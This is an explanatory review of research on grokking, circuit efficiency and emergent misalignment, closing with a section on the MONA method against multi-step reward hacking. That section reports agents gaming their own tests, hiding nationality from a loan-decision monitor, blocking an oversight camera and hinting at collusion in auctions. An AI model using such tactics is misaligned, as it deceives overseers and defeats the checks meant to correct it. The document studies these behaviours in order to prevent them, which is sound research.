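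Networks often lose old skills when they learn new ones, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Ungrokking is a special case, but the networks had nothing new to learn, because the smaller dataset contained only sums they already answered correctly.

This is the most convincing of the four results, because it is hard to explain if grokking is only the delayed discovery of a general solution. If the delay came from the difficulty of finding a good representation of numbers, or from reaching the right solution by chance, removing some sums from the training data would not obviously make the network lose that solution. The theory also gave a reason to look for the effect before anyone had seen it.

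Varma confirmed to AXRP that the theory predicts the existence of a critical dataset size that doesn't depend on weight decay, but not its value. He also recalled that ungrokking took longer with weaker weight decay, as expected, but the team didn't publish that result.

### Semi-grokking

At the critical size, the two circuits are equally efficient, and the outcome depends on how logits grow with the parameters, as in the toy model. The network may end up using only one circuit, in which case it either groks or doesn't. If training instead produces a mixture of the two, test accuracy may rise from poor to middling long after the network has memorised its training data. The researchers call this *semi-grokking*.

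In the toy model, test accuracy would jump from 0 to 100% as soon as the generalising weight passed the memorising one, so a mixture of the two circuits wouldn't produce middling accuracy. In a real network, Varma told AXRP, the generalising circuit is more confident about some sums than others, so it can determine the answer to some while the memorising circuit still determines the rest.

Semi-grokking was difficult to find. Networks take far longer to grok as the dataset shrinks, and the critical size was well below the smallest dataset on which anyone had shown grokking. The critical size also varies between random seeds. Varma and colleagues therefore trained 200 networks, with 10 seeds at each of 20 dataset sizes from 1,500 to 2,050 examples. They chose sizes slightly above their estimate of the critical size, hoping that some networks would by chance have evenly matched circuits.

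At least 6 of the 200 runs showed clear semi-grokking when training ended, and one of these finished at 83% test accuracy. Many others stayed at middling accuracy for millions of epochs (passes through the training data) before they generalised fully. In one run with 1,532 examples, which the researchers say they cherry-picked, test accuracy rose to about 55% after 8 million epochs and stayed there for another 10 million. Then the parameter norm suddenly dropped, and accuracy rose to 100%. The researchers suspect that the network had learned a more efficient generalising circuit at that point.

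They also guess that many of the semi-grokked networks would have generalised fully with more training. If so, semi-grokking may often be a stage in slow grokking rather than a final balance between two circuits. The result also supports the theory less strongly than ungrokking does, because failing to find any semi-grokking wouldn't have refuted the theory.

### Differences between seeds

In all of this work, the random seed had a large effect on how efficient a network's circuits were, even with the same task and dataset size. Efficiency varied especially widely among memorising circuits, and the best of them were more efficient than generalising ones.

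For generalising circuits, one possible cause of the variation is the choice of key frequencies. These are usually the frequencies that happened to be strongest before training, and some sets may need smaller parameters than others. A basic part of the theory is that a larger norm produces larger logits, but the variation is large enough to hide this when all the generalising networks are plotted together. The relationship appears only among networks with the same seed and dataset size.

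A network's test accuracy also depends on its earlier training. One network that started from random parameters reached about 70% test accuracy with roughly 2,000 examples. Networks trained first on the full dataset and then on only 800 to 1,000 examples ended at about the same accuracy. Varma and colleagues conclude that the critical dataset size is an oversimplified concept, because the starting point and course of training affect which circuits a network finds.

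The same comparison shows that training doesn't always find the most efficient solution. At small dataset sizes, networks that began with a generalising circuit always reached a lower training loss than those that began with random parameters. Efficiency helps to predict which of the available circuits the network will end up using, but there may be a better circuit that training never finds.

### Tests by other researchers

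Later experiments support parts of this account and complicate others.

The best new evidence on learning speed comes from Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, who trained two-layer transformers of many sizes on division modulo a prime. They measured how long each size took to generalise and how long it took to memorise random labels containing the same amount of information. Small networks generalised without delay, even when they had more than enough capacity to memorise the data. As networks got larger, memorising sped up more than generalising did. Consistent grokking began near the size at which memorising became faster than generalising, although the two sizes differed by a systematic amount.

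Their fitted curves also implied that no network size would grok consistently for primes above about 168. For the primes 197 and 199, no size they tried showed a delay in all ten runs. This fits the toy model, in which the delay disappears unless the memorising circuit has a head start.

The theory also implies that the parameter norm should fall as the efficient circuit takes over. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) found a lower norm at generalisation than at memorisation in all 14 of its runs with a clear delay. Networks whose norm shrank faster grokked sooner, but their norm at the end of memorisation did not predict how soon they grokked. However, in *When Data Falls Short*, Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025) saw norms rise in networks that still generalised, including some without weight decay, so generalisation does not always require a falling norm.

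Singh and colleagues also put the critical size for modular addition and subtraction at about 25% of the data, because their networks didn't grok with less. That estimate looks too high, since the DeepMind network trained on 1,532 examples, only 12% of the data, still generalised fully. It took about 18 million epochs to do so, whereas Singh and colleagues stopped after 30,000 at most and may have missed very slow grokking.

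They got networks to generalise from less data within that budget by training them to copy the output probabilities of a teacher network that had already grokked the same operation with a different modulus. Networks trained this way generalised from 20% of the data. Efficiency may still matter here, but the number of examples isn't the only thing that decides the outcome, since the teacher's probabilities carry information that the answers alone don't.

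In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, Ootani (2026) found a sharp data threshold in a transformer with only 11,856 parameters. On the task a·b + c·d modulo 10, none of five networks generalised when trained on 10% of the possible inputs, three did at 20%, and all five did at 40%. 10% was enough for the same task modulo 7. Ootani describes the critical dataset size as the mechanistic counterpart of this threshold, but didn't measure the efficiency of any circuits.

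As Ootani strengthened weight decay in these experiments, the share of networks that grokked rose from 20% to 90%, then fell to zero. This is consistent with the overlapping curves for ungrokking, because DeepMind's prediction is about the state a network reaches if training runs long enough and weight decay isn't too strong. Ootani trained for a limited time, so weak weight decay could leave a network without enough time to switch circuits, and very strong weight decay can presumably stop any circuit from growing.

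Three striking effects that Ootani saw in single runs disappeared when he repeated the training with more seeds. In one case, a task that had seemed too hard for the network only needed more data. This is a good reason to give little weight to the details of any single semi-grokking run.

### Beyond arithmetic

The number of training examples isn't always the right measure of how hard a dataset is to memorise. *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (2024) applied the circuit-efficiency explanation to networks that learn basic facts and further facts that follow from them. A memorising circuit stores both kinds, whereas a generalising circuit derives the second kind from the first and stores at most twice the number of basic facts.

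Suppose there are 100 basic facts and 300 that follow from them. Memorising means storing 400 items, and generalising means storing at most 200. Doubling the whole dataset raises these numbers to 800 and at most 400, so the ratio between them stays the same. Adding only another 300 facts that follow from the original 100 means storing 700 items to memorise but still at most 200 to generalise, which favours generalising much more. Likewise, in the experiments, how fast networks grokked depended on the ratio of inferred to basic facts, and a larger dataset alone didn't make them grok faster. In modular addition, a larger dataset also raises this ratio, because every extra sum follows from the same rule.

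Some evidence suggests that language models have a critical dataset size as well. *Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective* (Zhu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) reports one in simple language models whose initial parameters and weight decay were adjusted to produce grokking. The transition was smoother than in arithmetic, and larger models needed more data to reach it.

Varma and colleagues would expect a smoother transition in language models. Their explanation of the sudden jump depends on there being no intermediate circuits between the memorising and generalising ones. A language model has to learn spelling, grammar, arithmetic and much else, probably with many circuits that differ in speed and efficiency. Efficiency is also harder to define in a language model, because no single circuit gets all the training data right.

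Language models can lose a general rule even when nobody removes any data. In *Natural Ungrokking* (Li and Sreedhar, 2026), a small model training on web text learned that "she" should follow a phrase such as "Sue cried because". It got 94% of these cases right by step 925 and almost none by step 3,500, although the data still contained examples of the rule. The more common pattern, "he", had displaced it. When the same kind of model trained on simple children's stories, which contain many more examples of the rule, it kept the rule in all nine runs.

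The name deliberately recalls the DeepMind result, but the cause seems to be different. In ungrokking, both circuits fit the remaining training data, and training favors the one that needs less parameter norm. Li and Sreedhar's model, by contrast, lost accuracy when it dropped the rule, because "he" is wrong after "Sue". They found that the frequency of supporting examples predicted whether a rule survived, but they didn't measure how much parameter norm each pattern needed. Restoring those examples after the collapse didn't reliably bring the rule back, even at up to three times their frequency in the children's stories.

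## Rival explanations, and whether efficiency predicts which goal is learned

In the circuit-efficiency theory, efficiency matters because weight decay penalises the larger parameters that memorising needs. But some networks grok without weight decay. Varma and colleagues call this the biggest limitation of their explanation and accept that it leaves the explanation incomplete. Grokking without weight decay is slower and often much harder to produce. With weight decay switched off, 20% of Ootani's tiny transformers still grokked addition modulo 10.

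### Gradient descent's own preference

Varma and colleagues reply that something else probably favours the generalising circuit too, such as a bias in gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss. The speed of the switch would then depend on the sum of both effects. Grokking would slow down as weight decay got weaker but would still happen without any, which is what researchers see. This reply is speculation that they didn't test.

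Some theory supports the efficiency explanation. Mathematicians have shown that, for a broad class of networks, gradient descent tends towards solutions with a large *margin* relative to their parameter norm, even without weight decay. The margin is the gap between the right answer's score and that of the nearest wrong one. A large margin for a given parameter norm is very close to what Varma and colleagues mean by efficiency.

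It also means that a network can become more efficient while its norm rises. In a simple two-layer network, doubling every parameter quadruples the outputs. Suppose a memorising solution has a norm of 10 and a margin of 2. Scaling it up to a norm of 20 would raise its margin to 8. If a generalising solution with a norm of 20 and a margin of 12 replaces the original, the network becomes more efficient even though its norm doubles.

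*Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* (2023) tested two-layer networks without weight decay, using steps so small that random noise in training couldn't act as a hidden regulariser. The networks still grokked, but gradually. With weight decay, the same set-up produced a sharp jump after about 10 million steps. This gives the reply some support, and weight decay may cause much of the suddenness.

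The built-in bias may not be enough to keep a general solution, though. In *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026), a network without weight decay grokked and later stopped generalising. With a weight decay of only 0.01, test accuracy dipped slightly and then stayed near its peak for a long time.

Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, suggested a more direct test in his interview with Varma. If another kind of efficiency causes grokking without weight decay, a network that grokked this way should still ungrok when someone removes enough of its training examples. Varma agreed that the theory predicts this, but warned that dataset size might not be the right thing to vary for every kind of efficiency.

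### From lazy to rich learning

In *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) explain the delay without using efficiency. A network's features are the quantities it computes from an input to reach an answer. In *lazy* training, the features barely change and the network only learns to combine the ones it started with, while in *rich* training it learns new features. Kumar and colleagues propose that a network groks when it first fits the training data lazily and learns useful features only later.

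A lazy network behaves almost like its straight-line approximation around its starting parameters w₀:

f(w, x) ≈ f(w₀, x) + ∇f(w₀, x) · (w − w₀).

Suppose a network computes w²x, where w is its only parameter. If w starts at 10, raising the output from 100x to 101x requires increasing w by only about 0.05, and the slope of w², which is 2w, barely changes, from 20 to 20.1. If w starts at 0.1, raising the output by the same amount requires increasing w to about 1, and the slope grows tenfold. Large starting parameters therefore make training lazy. Kumar and colleagues think this is why earlier researchers found a link between grokking and a large initial norm.

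Their main example is a network learning a quadratic function of D input numbers. The network needs on the order of D² examples if it keeps its starting features, but roughly D if it learns new ones. With a training set between those sizes, it can fit the training data early and do badly on new inputs, then generalise once its features improve. They trained it with plain gradient descent and no weight decay, and it grokked while its parameter norm rose. The norm also rose when a small network grokked modular addition without weight decay.

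To control laziness directly, they multiplied the network's output by a number α. A larger α makes training lazier without changing the initial parameters. Adjusting α alone could lengthen or remove the delay, on images of handwritten digits and in a one-layer transformer doing modular addition. In the transformer, raising weight decay from 1 to 5 removed the delay, and raising α from 0.5 to 1.4 brought it back. On this account, weight decay helps because it forces the features to change.

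Kumar and colleagues agree with Varma's theory that there are two kinds of solution and that the memorising kind is stronger at first. They reject its third ingredient, efficiency, because their generalising solutions had larger norms than the memorising ones. A rising norm alone isn't enough to reject it, as the margin example shows. But they trained with squared error, which fits outputs to particular values, so a larger norm doesn't bring extra confidence. This makes their result a more serious counterexample, though an imperfect one, since the early, lazy solution didn't fit the training data perfectly and the two solutions weren't compared at exactly equal loss.

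Their theory has gaps too. They found that the transformer with weight decay stopped behaving lazily very early and still grokked, so they call the shift from lazy to rich learning a sufficient but not necessary cause of delayed generalisation. Ungrokking is also hard to explain with this theory, or with any theory that attributes the delay only to the time a network takes to find good features.

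### When rounding errors stop training

Another rival explanation concerns why so many networks fail to grok without weight decay. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues, 2025) attributes this failure to rounding errors.

Softmax turns logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. If the right answer's logit leads a wrong one's by 17, the wrong answer adds only e⁻¹⁷, or about 0.00000004, to the sum for every 1 that the right answer adds. Standard 32-bit arithmetic can't represent so small an addition to 1, so the sum stays at exactly 1. Once every wrong answer's contribution is rounded away, the computed loss is zero and the right answer's logit gets no further training signal. Prieto and colleagues call this *softmax collapse*.

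Logits grow this large because, once the training answers are right, scaling up the weights is an easy way to reduce the loss further. In the output layers, the researchers found that updates lined up with the direction that scales up the weights, with a similarity of up to 0.9, where 1 is a perfect match. The network becomes more confident without changing any of its answers, until rounding stops further learning.

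They tested this on networks trained without weight decay on 40% of the sums modulo 113, where test accuracy normally stays at chance. In one experiment, they replaced the exponential in softmax with a function that grows linearly for positive logits (x + 1) and equals 1/(1 − x) for negative ones. The networks grokked, and their norms increased substantially. Using 64-bit arithmetic also delayed the collapse and let some networks get further, though not when the training set was too small.

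In another experiment, they used a method called ⊥Grad, which removes the part of each update that points along the existing parameters, so updates can't simply scale the parameters up. Networks trained this way generalised without first going through a memorising phase, and one reached 100% test accuracy within 400 steps.

These results show that grokking requires neither weight decay nor a falling norm, but they are weaker evidence against the efficiency explanation. If a network can hardly grow along its current direction, it has to lower its loss mainly by producing better logits with roughly the same norm, as an efficient circuit does. Prieto and colleagues explain well why training stalls or wastes time, but explaining why the network then learns addition instead of another way of memorising requires some further preference.

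They also found that the delay depends on how the numbers are written. Networks usually receive each number as a list of 113 digits, all 0 except for a single 1. When the researchers used random 14-digit binary codes instead, memorising became harder and the networks generalised with no delay. Varma's theory would predict this if the new codes stop the networks from learning the memorising circuit first.

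### Geometry and the newest theories

Geometric accounts look at how a network divides up the space of possible inputs. Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024), in *Grokking and the Geometry of Circuit Formation*, report that circuits move away from the training examples during training. The network's behaviour near those examples then becomes more stable, which should help it handle new inputs and *adversarial* ones, meaning inputs that someone has altered slightly to cause a mistake. They also report grokking in language models that predict the next character.

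This account predicts that resistance to adversarial inputs should also arrive late, which the efficiency explanation doesn't directly predict. *Delayed Robustness Is Not Grokking* (2026) disputes that this delay is the same phenomenon as grokking. The paper also splits softmax collapse into two kinds, one in which small terms vanish when added to large ones and another in which they round to zero by themselves.

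*Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) objects that any theory based on parameter norm ignores how the network arranges its features, and that this arrangement determines what the network has learned. This is a fair criticism of norm as a complete description. But the geometric accounts mostly describe what changes, and a preference for small norms could partly explain why.

Recent theory still relies on weight decay. *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (2026) lists several new accounts that treat grokking as a phase transition, including one in which weight decay moves the network towards lower-norm solutions among those with zero training loss. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) gives a similar account, in which the network first fits the data and then slowly reduces its norm. It also states that, to its authors' knowledge, networks can't grok regression tasks without weight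 decay. Kumar's quadratic task appears to be a counterexample, so Kumar and the 2025 paper disagree about either the facts or what counts as grokking.

No single theory explains all the evidence. Efficiency is still the best explanation of ungrokking, but lazy training and rounding errors explain more about when the delay before generalization appears and how long it lasts. Several of these causes could easily operate in the same network.

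### What a grokked circuit can do next

A jump in test accuracy suggests that a network has learned a general rule. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) checked how far the rule extends to new facts.

The experiment used questions that join two facts, such as when Barack's wife was born. To answer, the network has to find the linking person, Michelle, and then look up her birth year. The training data described an artificial world of 2,000 entities and 40,000 facts. The network saw 2,000 of these facts only individually, never in the joined training questions. It fitted its training data after about 100,000 steps. Over the next 200,000 steps, its middle layers began to produce the correct linking entity on the held-out questions, but the network did not use that entity reliably until about a million steps.

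The researchers then taught the grokked network 2,000 new facts. If a new fact came first in the question, the network could often find the link and complete the answer immediately. If the new fact came second, the network found the link but failed to answer, so only part of the circuit had transferred.

The researchers gave another network extra joined questions in which the held-out facts came second. It produced a typical grokking curve without finding the linking entity. It did about as well as the others on the original test but couldn't combine new facts with old ones. A late rise in accuracy therefore doesn't show which method a network has learned. These experiments used transformers that reuse the same parameters in every layer, so the results may not apply to ordinary transformers.

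Networks that learn the same method can still differ in what they learn next. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) trained networks on addition modulo 31 and changed only how strongly the training signal reached each neuron. With ordinary training, the circuit used the equivalent of about 154 of the 256 neurons in the first layer. When every neuron received an equally strong signal, it used about 254. Both networks learned the dial method, and their training losses and norms were within a few per cent of each other.

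The spread-out circuits were more robust when the researchers deleted neurons at random, while the concentrated ones adapted to subtraction about twice as fast, largely by using their spare neurons. So parameter norm and loss can't predict everything about a solution, even in a network this small.

### From efficient circuits to cheap goals

When Filan asked why anyone worried about AI should study grokking, Varma described a broader research area he called the science of deep learning. He wanted to find general facts about what kinds of program a given training process and dataset will produce, and so how the trained network will behave in new situations, whereas interpretability researchers usually analyse one trained network. He considered this work important and neglected, partly because it is a risky investment for a company that can improve its models more predictably in other ways.

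Varma was also one of Shah's co-authors on *Goal Misgeneralization* in 2022. When Filan asked what connected the two projects, Varma said that an engineer could contribute to both without much research experience. He spoke about which programs training finds but didn't say that efficiency predicts which goal is learned.

The conjecture is that if two goals fit the training data equally well, training may favour the one the network can represent more efficiently. "More efficiently" could mean with a smaller parameter norm, but Varma suggested other possibilities to Filan. A circuit might need fewer parameters, resist interference from other circuits better, or be more likely to exist in weak form when training starts.

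A possible halfway case between arithmetic and goals is small transformers that can answer some questions either by using examples in the prompt or by recalling what they learned in training. Varma and colleagues cite an experiment in which networks without weight decay gradually switched from using the prompt to recall, while networks with weight decay kept using the prompt. They suggest, as a hypothesis about someone else's result, that using the prompt is the more general and efficient method.

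The most efficient goal to learn could easily be the wrong one. In modular addition, the efficient circuit happens to be the one researchers want. In CoinRun, "go right" may be more efficient than "get the coin" because it doesn't require the agent to recognise coins. More data of the same kind wouldn't help. A memorising circuit becomes less efficient with every extra example, but "go right" works on any number of levels with the coin at the end. The critical dataset size marks where a general rule becomes more efficient than memorisation, so it can't be used to predict which of two general rules an agent will learn.

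The conjecture also needs a way to measure a goal's efficiency before looking at what the model learned. Otherwise, anyone can explain any outcome by calling the learned goal the more efficient one.

### Broad and narrow misalignment

The closest test so far comes from language models. Fine-tuning a well-behaved model on a narrow set of bad responses, such as insecure code, can make it behave badly on unrelated questions, which researchers call *emergent misalignment*. This raises the same question about inductive bias as goal misgeneralization, though it isn't strictly an example of it, because the training examples really are bad. A model trained on harmful medical advice could learn to give bad advice only about medicine, or to be harmful in general. Both fit the examples, and models often learn to be harmful in general.

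Anna Soligo, Edward Turner, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda compared these two solutions in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (2026). Rajamanoharan and Nanda work at Google DeepMind. The group first had to produce a model that was harmful only in the narrow domain, since ordinary fine-tuning tended to give the broad result. They did this by adding a penalty to the loss:

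total loss = loss on the bad advice + λ × KL.

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the fine-tuned model's predictions have moved from the original model's, here on questions from other domains. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the original model gives a safe answer a probability of 0.9 and an unsafe one 0.1. If fine-tuning changes these to 0.5 each, the divergence from the new predictions to the old is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51. If the predictions don't change, the divergence is zero. The model can therefore learn the bad medical advice without incurring the penalty, as long as it answers other questions as before.

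This worked, which shows that a model can learn the narrow solution. The researchers then compared the narrow and broad solutions on the original training examples. The broad solution was more efficient, reaching a lower loss for a given size of change to the model. It was also more stable, losing less performance when they slightly disturbed each solution. It also had more influence on the model's predictions of ordinary pretraining text, which suggests that pretraining had already given the model something like a general concept of harmfulness.

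This supports the conjecture. Two solutions fit the same examples, and training normally finds the one that requires a smaller change to the pretrained model, which can be measured without knowing which solution training finds. But in the grokking experiments, the relevant quantity was the norm of a whole network trained from scratch. Being harmful in general is presumably not a simpler idea than giving bad medical advice. It may require a smaller change because the model already represents it and fine-tuning only has to strengthen it.

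The comparison also can't rule out that another method would find a more efficient narrow solution than the penalty did. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for alternatives by varying how the learning rate (the size of each training step) rose and fell while a 32-billion-parameter model learned to give risky financial advice. None of the 29 schedules they tried clearly gave better behaviour on other questions at a similar or lower training loss. This fits the finding that the broad solution is easy to reach. However, the researchers acknowledge that the runs may all have ended at the same solution, and they compared loss but not parameter norm.

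They did find more evidence that the starting model matters. Its internal activity on a question before the narrow fine-tuning predicted 20–50% of the variation in how well it behaved on that question afterwards, which leaves much of the variation to be explained by the training data. *Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment Through the Lens of Data-Mediated Transfer* found that even "broad" misalignment spreads more readily to questions with a structure similar to the training examples.

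Some of the behaviour is also fragile. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to fix misaligned models almost immediately, but much of this effect came from differences in response length. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, they could push models back and forth between good and bad behaviour. A measure of efficiency could also reflect superficial features of the data like these, along with the intended difference between two goals.

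It isn't clear what to expect from larger models. A more capable model might already have a representation of "bad at medicine but fine otherwise", which would make the narrow solution more efficient. It might equally have a stronger general concept of bad behaviour and generalise more broadly. Commercial training also mixes many kinds of data, so there may be dozens of candidate solutions. Nobody has yet measured their efficiency in advance and correctly predicted which one a large model would learn.

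## Training with short-sighted optimisation to prevent reward hacking

Inductive bias matters most when several solutions earn the same reward. In reward hacking, the unwanted solution earns more, so reinforcement learning pushes a model towards it. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes changing which rewards count towards each action. This method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, removes the incentive for one class of hacks, including hacks that nobody would recognise.

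### Hacks that need more than one step

Sometimes a single action earns an undeserved reward, as when a chatbot flatters a user and gets a high rating. Farquhar and colleagues call this *single-step reward hacking*. In *multi-step reward hacking*, the reward depends on at least two actions, none of which would be enough alone.

Suppose an agent writes both a program and the tests for it. It starts with ten tests that are correct but very easy, then writes a bad program that passes them all. This strategy works only if the agent takes both steps, because the easy tests would do little harm if a good program followed, and the bad program would fail a decent set of tests.

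A step ends when the agent receives a reward or a response it can react to. A step could be a whole chatbot reply or a single request to a website.

Hacks that take more steps are harder to catch. There are many more possible sequences of actions than single actions, and an early action can spoil the evidence an overseer would later use to judge the result. The agent can also reach situations that no person has seen before. When DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, its 37th move in the second game looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. The reward in Go is winning, so a baffling strategy that wins is a good one. If the reward is imperfect, a baffling strategy with a high score could be brilliant or a hack, and the overseer may be unable to tell which.

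Developers usually deal with reward hacking by patching, which means changing the reward when they notice bad behaviour, so any hacking they miss goes unfixed. Another common remedy is process supervision, which rewards each step separately. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, treats it as a central defence for AI agents. But Farquhar and colleagues argue that step-by-step rewards aren't enough if training still counts later rewards towards earlier actions, because the agent then learns steps that look good and also set up a high final score.

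### How MONA credits an action

Ordinary reinforcement learning credits the action at step i with

rᵢ + γrᵢ₊₁ + γ²rᵢ₊₂ + … (up to the last step),

where rᵢ is the reward for step i and γ is the discount factor. The easy tests therefore get credit for the high score that the bad program earns later. MONA credits the same action only with

rᵢ + Aᵢ,

where Aᵢ is the overseer's approval, a judgement of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer has to make this judgement without seeing how things turn out.

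If MONA only dropped the later rewards, the agent would have little reason to take steps whose benefits come only later. The overseer's approval restores some foresight. In a blog post also called *MONA*, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah distinguish between foresight that comes from the optimisation, which can discover plans nobody has thought of, and foresight that comes from the reward, which covers only plans whose value the overseer can predict. MONA keeps only the second kind. The idea goes back to alignment researcher Paul Christiano's 2014 proposal for "approval-directed" agents.

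To illustrate the test-writing hack with invented numbers, suppose the agent writes thorough tests in half of its attempts and easy ones in the other half. The overseer checks only whether the tests are correct, and gives both kinds an approval of 0.8. The agent's code then passes 60% of the thorough tests or all of the easy ones. For simplicity, γ is 1 and the first step earns only the approval.

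| First step | Approval | Later reward for the code | Credit in ordinary RL | Credit in MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough tests | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| Easy tests | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 0.8 |

In the simple form of reinforcement learning described at the start, a strategy's score changes by its frequency times the gap between its credit and the average. In ordinary RL, the average credit is 1.6, so the score for easy tests rises by 0.5 × (1.8 − 1.6) = 0.1 and the score for thorough tests falls by 0.1. In MONA, both strategies get the average credit, so neither score changes. Training therefore doesn't encourage the agent to write easy tests, even though the overseer doesn't know that half of the tests are too easy.

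Suppose the overseer slightly prefers thorough tests and gives them 0.9. Ordinary RL compares 1.5 with 1.8, so the score for easy tests still rises, by 0.075. MONA compares 0.9 with 0.8, so the score for thorough tests rises by 0.025. To stop the hack in ordinary RL, the overseer would have to rate easy tests more than 0.4 below thorough ones, because easy tests bring 0.4 more reward later. The overseer would therefore need to know roughly how much the hack is worth, whereas in MONA any preference for thorough tests is enough.

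In the second step, both methods reward the agent for code that passes whatever tests it has written, so the agent still learns to program under MONA.

Farquhar and colleagues prove a more general version using a diagram with arrows from each action to the things it affects. In their terms, an agent has an incentive to control something if a path of arrows leads from its action, through that thing, to a reward that counts towards the action. In ordinary RL, such paths run through every later situation and reward, whereas in MONA they run only through the current situation, the immediate reward and the approval. A MONA agent can therefore still gain by influencing the approval, for instance by making a bad action look promising to a human rater.

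### Writing tests and then code

The researchers tried both methods on this kind of programming task with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small, fast Gemini model. In their main comparisons, the two methods used the same feedback and differed only in whether later rewards counted towards earlier actions.

The researchers used 1,149 short Python problems, 649 for training and 500 for evaluation. For each problem, the agent wrote ten tests and then code to pass them. A separate copy of Gemini 1.5 Flash, which didn't change during training, scored the tests from 0 to 1. It checked that each test used a valid input and expected the right output, but ignored how much of the problem the tests covered. The reward for the code was the share of the agent's own tests that it passed, minus a penalty for length. To measure the code's actual quality, the researchers ran it on separate high-quality tests that were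 not used in training.

Gemini was already good at problems like these, which left little for training to improve. The researchers therefore told it in the prompt that it was a bad programmer and should write an incorrect solution. They acknowledge that this probably had subtle effects on what the agent tried during training.

Across ten random seeds for each method, ordinary RL earned the higher training reward but did worse on the separate tests. MONA earned less and wrote better code. (The paper shows the results as training curves and gives no final scores.)

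One of the problems was to sort a list of numbers. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent wrote the same test ten times, with the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 as both the input and the expected output. Its program returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent called Python's sorting function. Later in training, the ordinary agent settled on repeating one test ten times and having its program return a fixed value. Both agents tried multi-step hacks during training, so a failure to discover them doesn't fully explain why the MONA agent didn't adopt them.

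The length penalty probably made easy tests more attractive. It was 0.002 per character, or between 0.2 and 1.0 for typical answers, while passing every test earned only 1. Very short programs can pass easy tests, so writing such tests increased the later reward for passing and reduced the length penalty. The comparison between the methods is still fair because the MONA agent faced the same penalty, but ordinary RL might have hacked less with a different reward.

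### Loan decisions from biased data

In the second experiment, the agent assessed invented applications for a $5,000 loan. The researchers labelled an application "accept" if the applicant's income was higher than their expenses and "reject" otherwise, then reversed 30% of the labels at random. They made every applicant whose final label was "accept" Welsh and every other applicant English. An agent could therefore match every final label by using nationality, but only 70% of them by comparing income with expenses.

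The agent first summarised the application, and a monitor, also Gemini 1.5 Flash, penalised any mention of nationality. The agent then made its decision using only its own summary. It received a reward of 1 if the decision matched the label and −1 if it didn't, so the bias in the labels carried over to the reward. The researchers wanted the agent to ignore nationality, which would give it an average reward of at most 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 1 = 0.4.

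To check whether nationality was affecting the decisions, the researchers also tested the agents on applications in which they had changed only the nationality and kept everything else, including the label, the same. They trained five seeds with each method.

| Measurement | Ordinary RL | MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for decisions | Close to the maximum of 1 | About 0.4 |
| Monitor's penalty, out of 1 | Below 0.002 | Below 0.002 |
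| Effect of changing the nationality | Reward falls sharply | Almost none |

The ordinary agent's summaries must have carried information about nationality that the monitor missed. The monitor rated both agents' behaviour as perfect. The researchers could see the difference only because they had built the dataset and knew that a fair agent couldn't score above 0.4.

A hack of this kind may take only one step, because the agent might be writing summaries that would sway any reader. To test this, the researchers gave the summaries to a copy of Gemini that had not gone through this training and compared its decisions with the agent's own. Early in training, the agent trained with ordinary RL gained little from making the decision itself, so its hack was effectively a single-step one. By the end, it had learned a multi-step hack, getting more out of its own summaries while the other model did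 somewhat worse with them.

In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's score, which rewarded the agent for mentioning nationality. The results hardly changed, and the agent still left nationality out of the text while using it in its decisions. They think this is because Gemini already tended not to mention an applicant's nationality, which shaped what it tried during training. The monitor's penalty therefore wasn't what taught the agent to leave nationality out. A model's tendencies from earlier training can have that effect by themselves, so a monitor may not stay reliable even if developers never train against it.

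### Blocking a camera

Language models were too awkward for studying long sequences of actions, so for its third experiment the group used a gridworld based on a 2015 idea by Stuart Armstrong. An agent on a 4 × 4 grid can push two boxes into a hole in the corner, earning 1 for each box and losing 0.01 for every step. The designers want it to push in only one, so a camera monitors the hole and ends the episode when it detects a box going in. But the agent can get both boxes in if it first blocks the camera's view with one of them.

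The researchers calculated the best strategy for an agent that receives a reward of 1 for the first box and -1 for the second. They used the value of each situation under this strategy as the approval. With this approval, an agent that considered only the next step did what the designers wanted, while agents that optimised over many steps learned to block the camera.

They also trained neural networks on this task with PPO, a standard algorithm, running each method ten times. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) calculated the final figures from data released by Google DeepMind. The networks trained with ordinary RL blocked the camera and scored twice in 91.5% of cases, and did the intended task in 7.7%. With MONA, the figures were 0.0% and 99.9%. Heath, an independent researcher, reran the simpler, non-neural version but took these figures from the original runs, so they confirm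 what the data contains but are not a new replication.

In another test, the researchers started with a network that always blocked the camera. Training with MONA stopped the blocking in about as many steps as it took to teach the intended behaviour from scratch. This is good evidence that MONA changes which behaviour training rewards, and doesn't just keep the agent from discovering the hack.

This experiment gives MONA the most help of the three because the approval comes from a solved version of the task, so it shows what MONA can do with an excellent overseer. MONA also worked in the programming and loan experiments, where the first-step feedback was much cruder.

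A fourth experiment was inconclusive because ordinary RL learned no hack for MONA to prevent. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and the researchers expected ordinary RL to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents explored several ways of colluding, such as hinting in their messages that they wouldn't bid aggressively in that round, and earned more when they colluded. But they always went back to bidding up to their limits, just as they did with MONA.

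### Where the approval comes from

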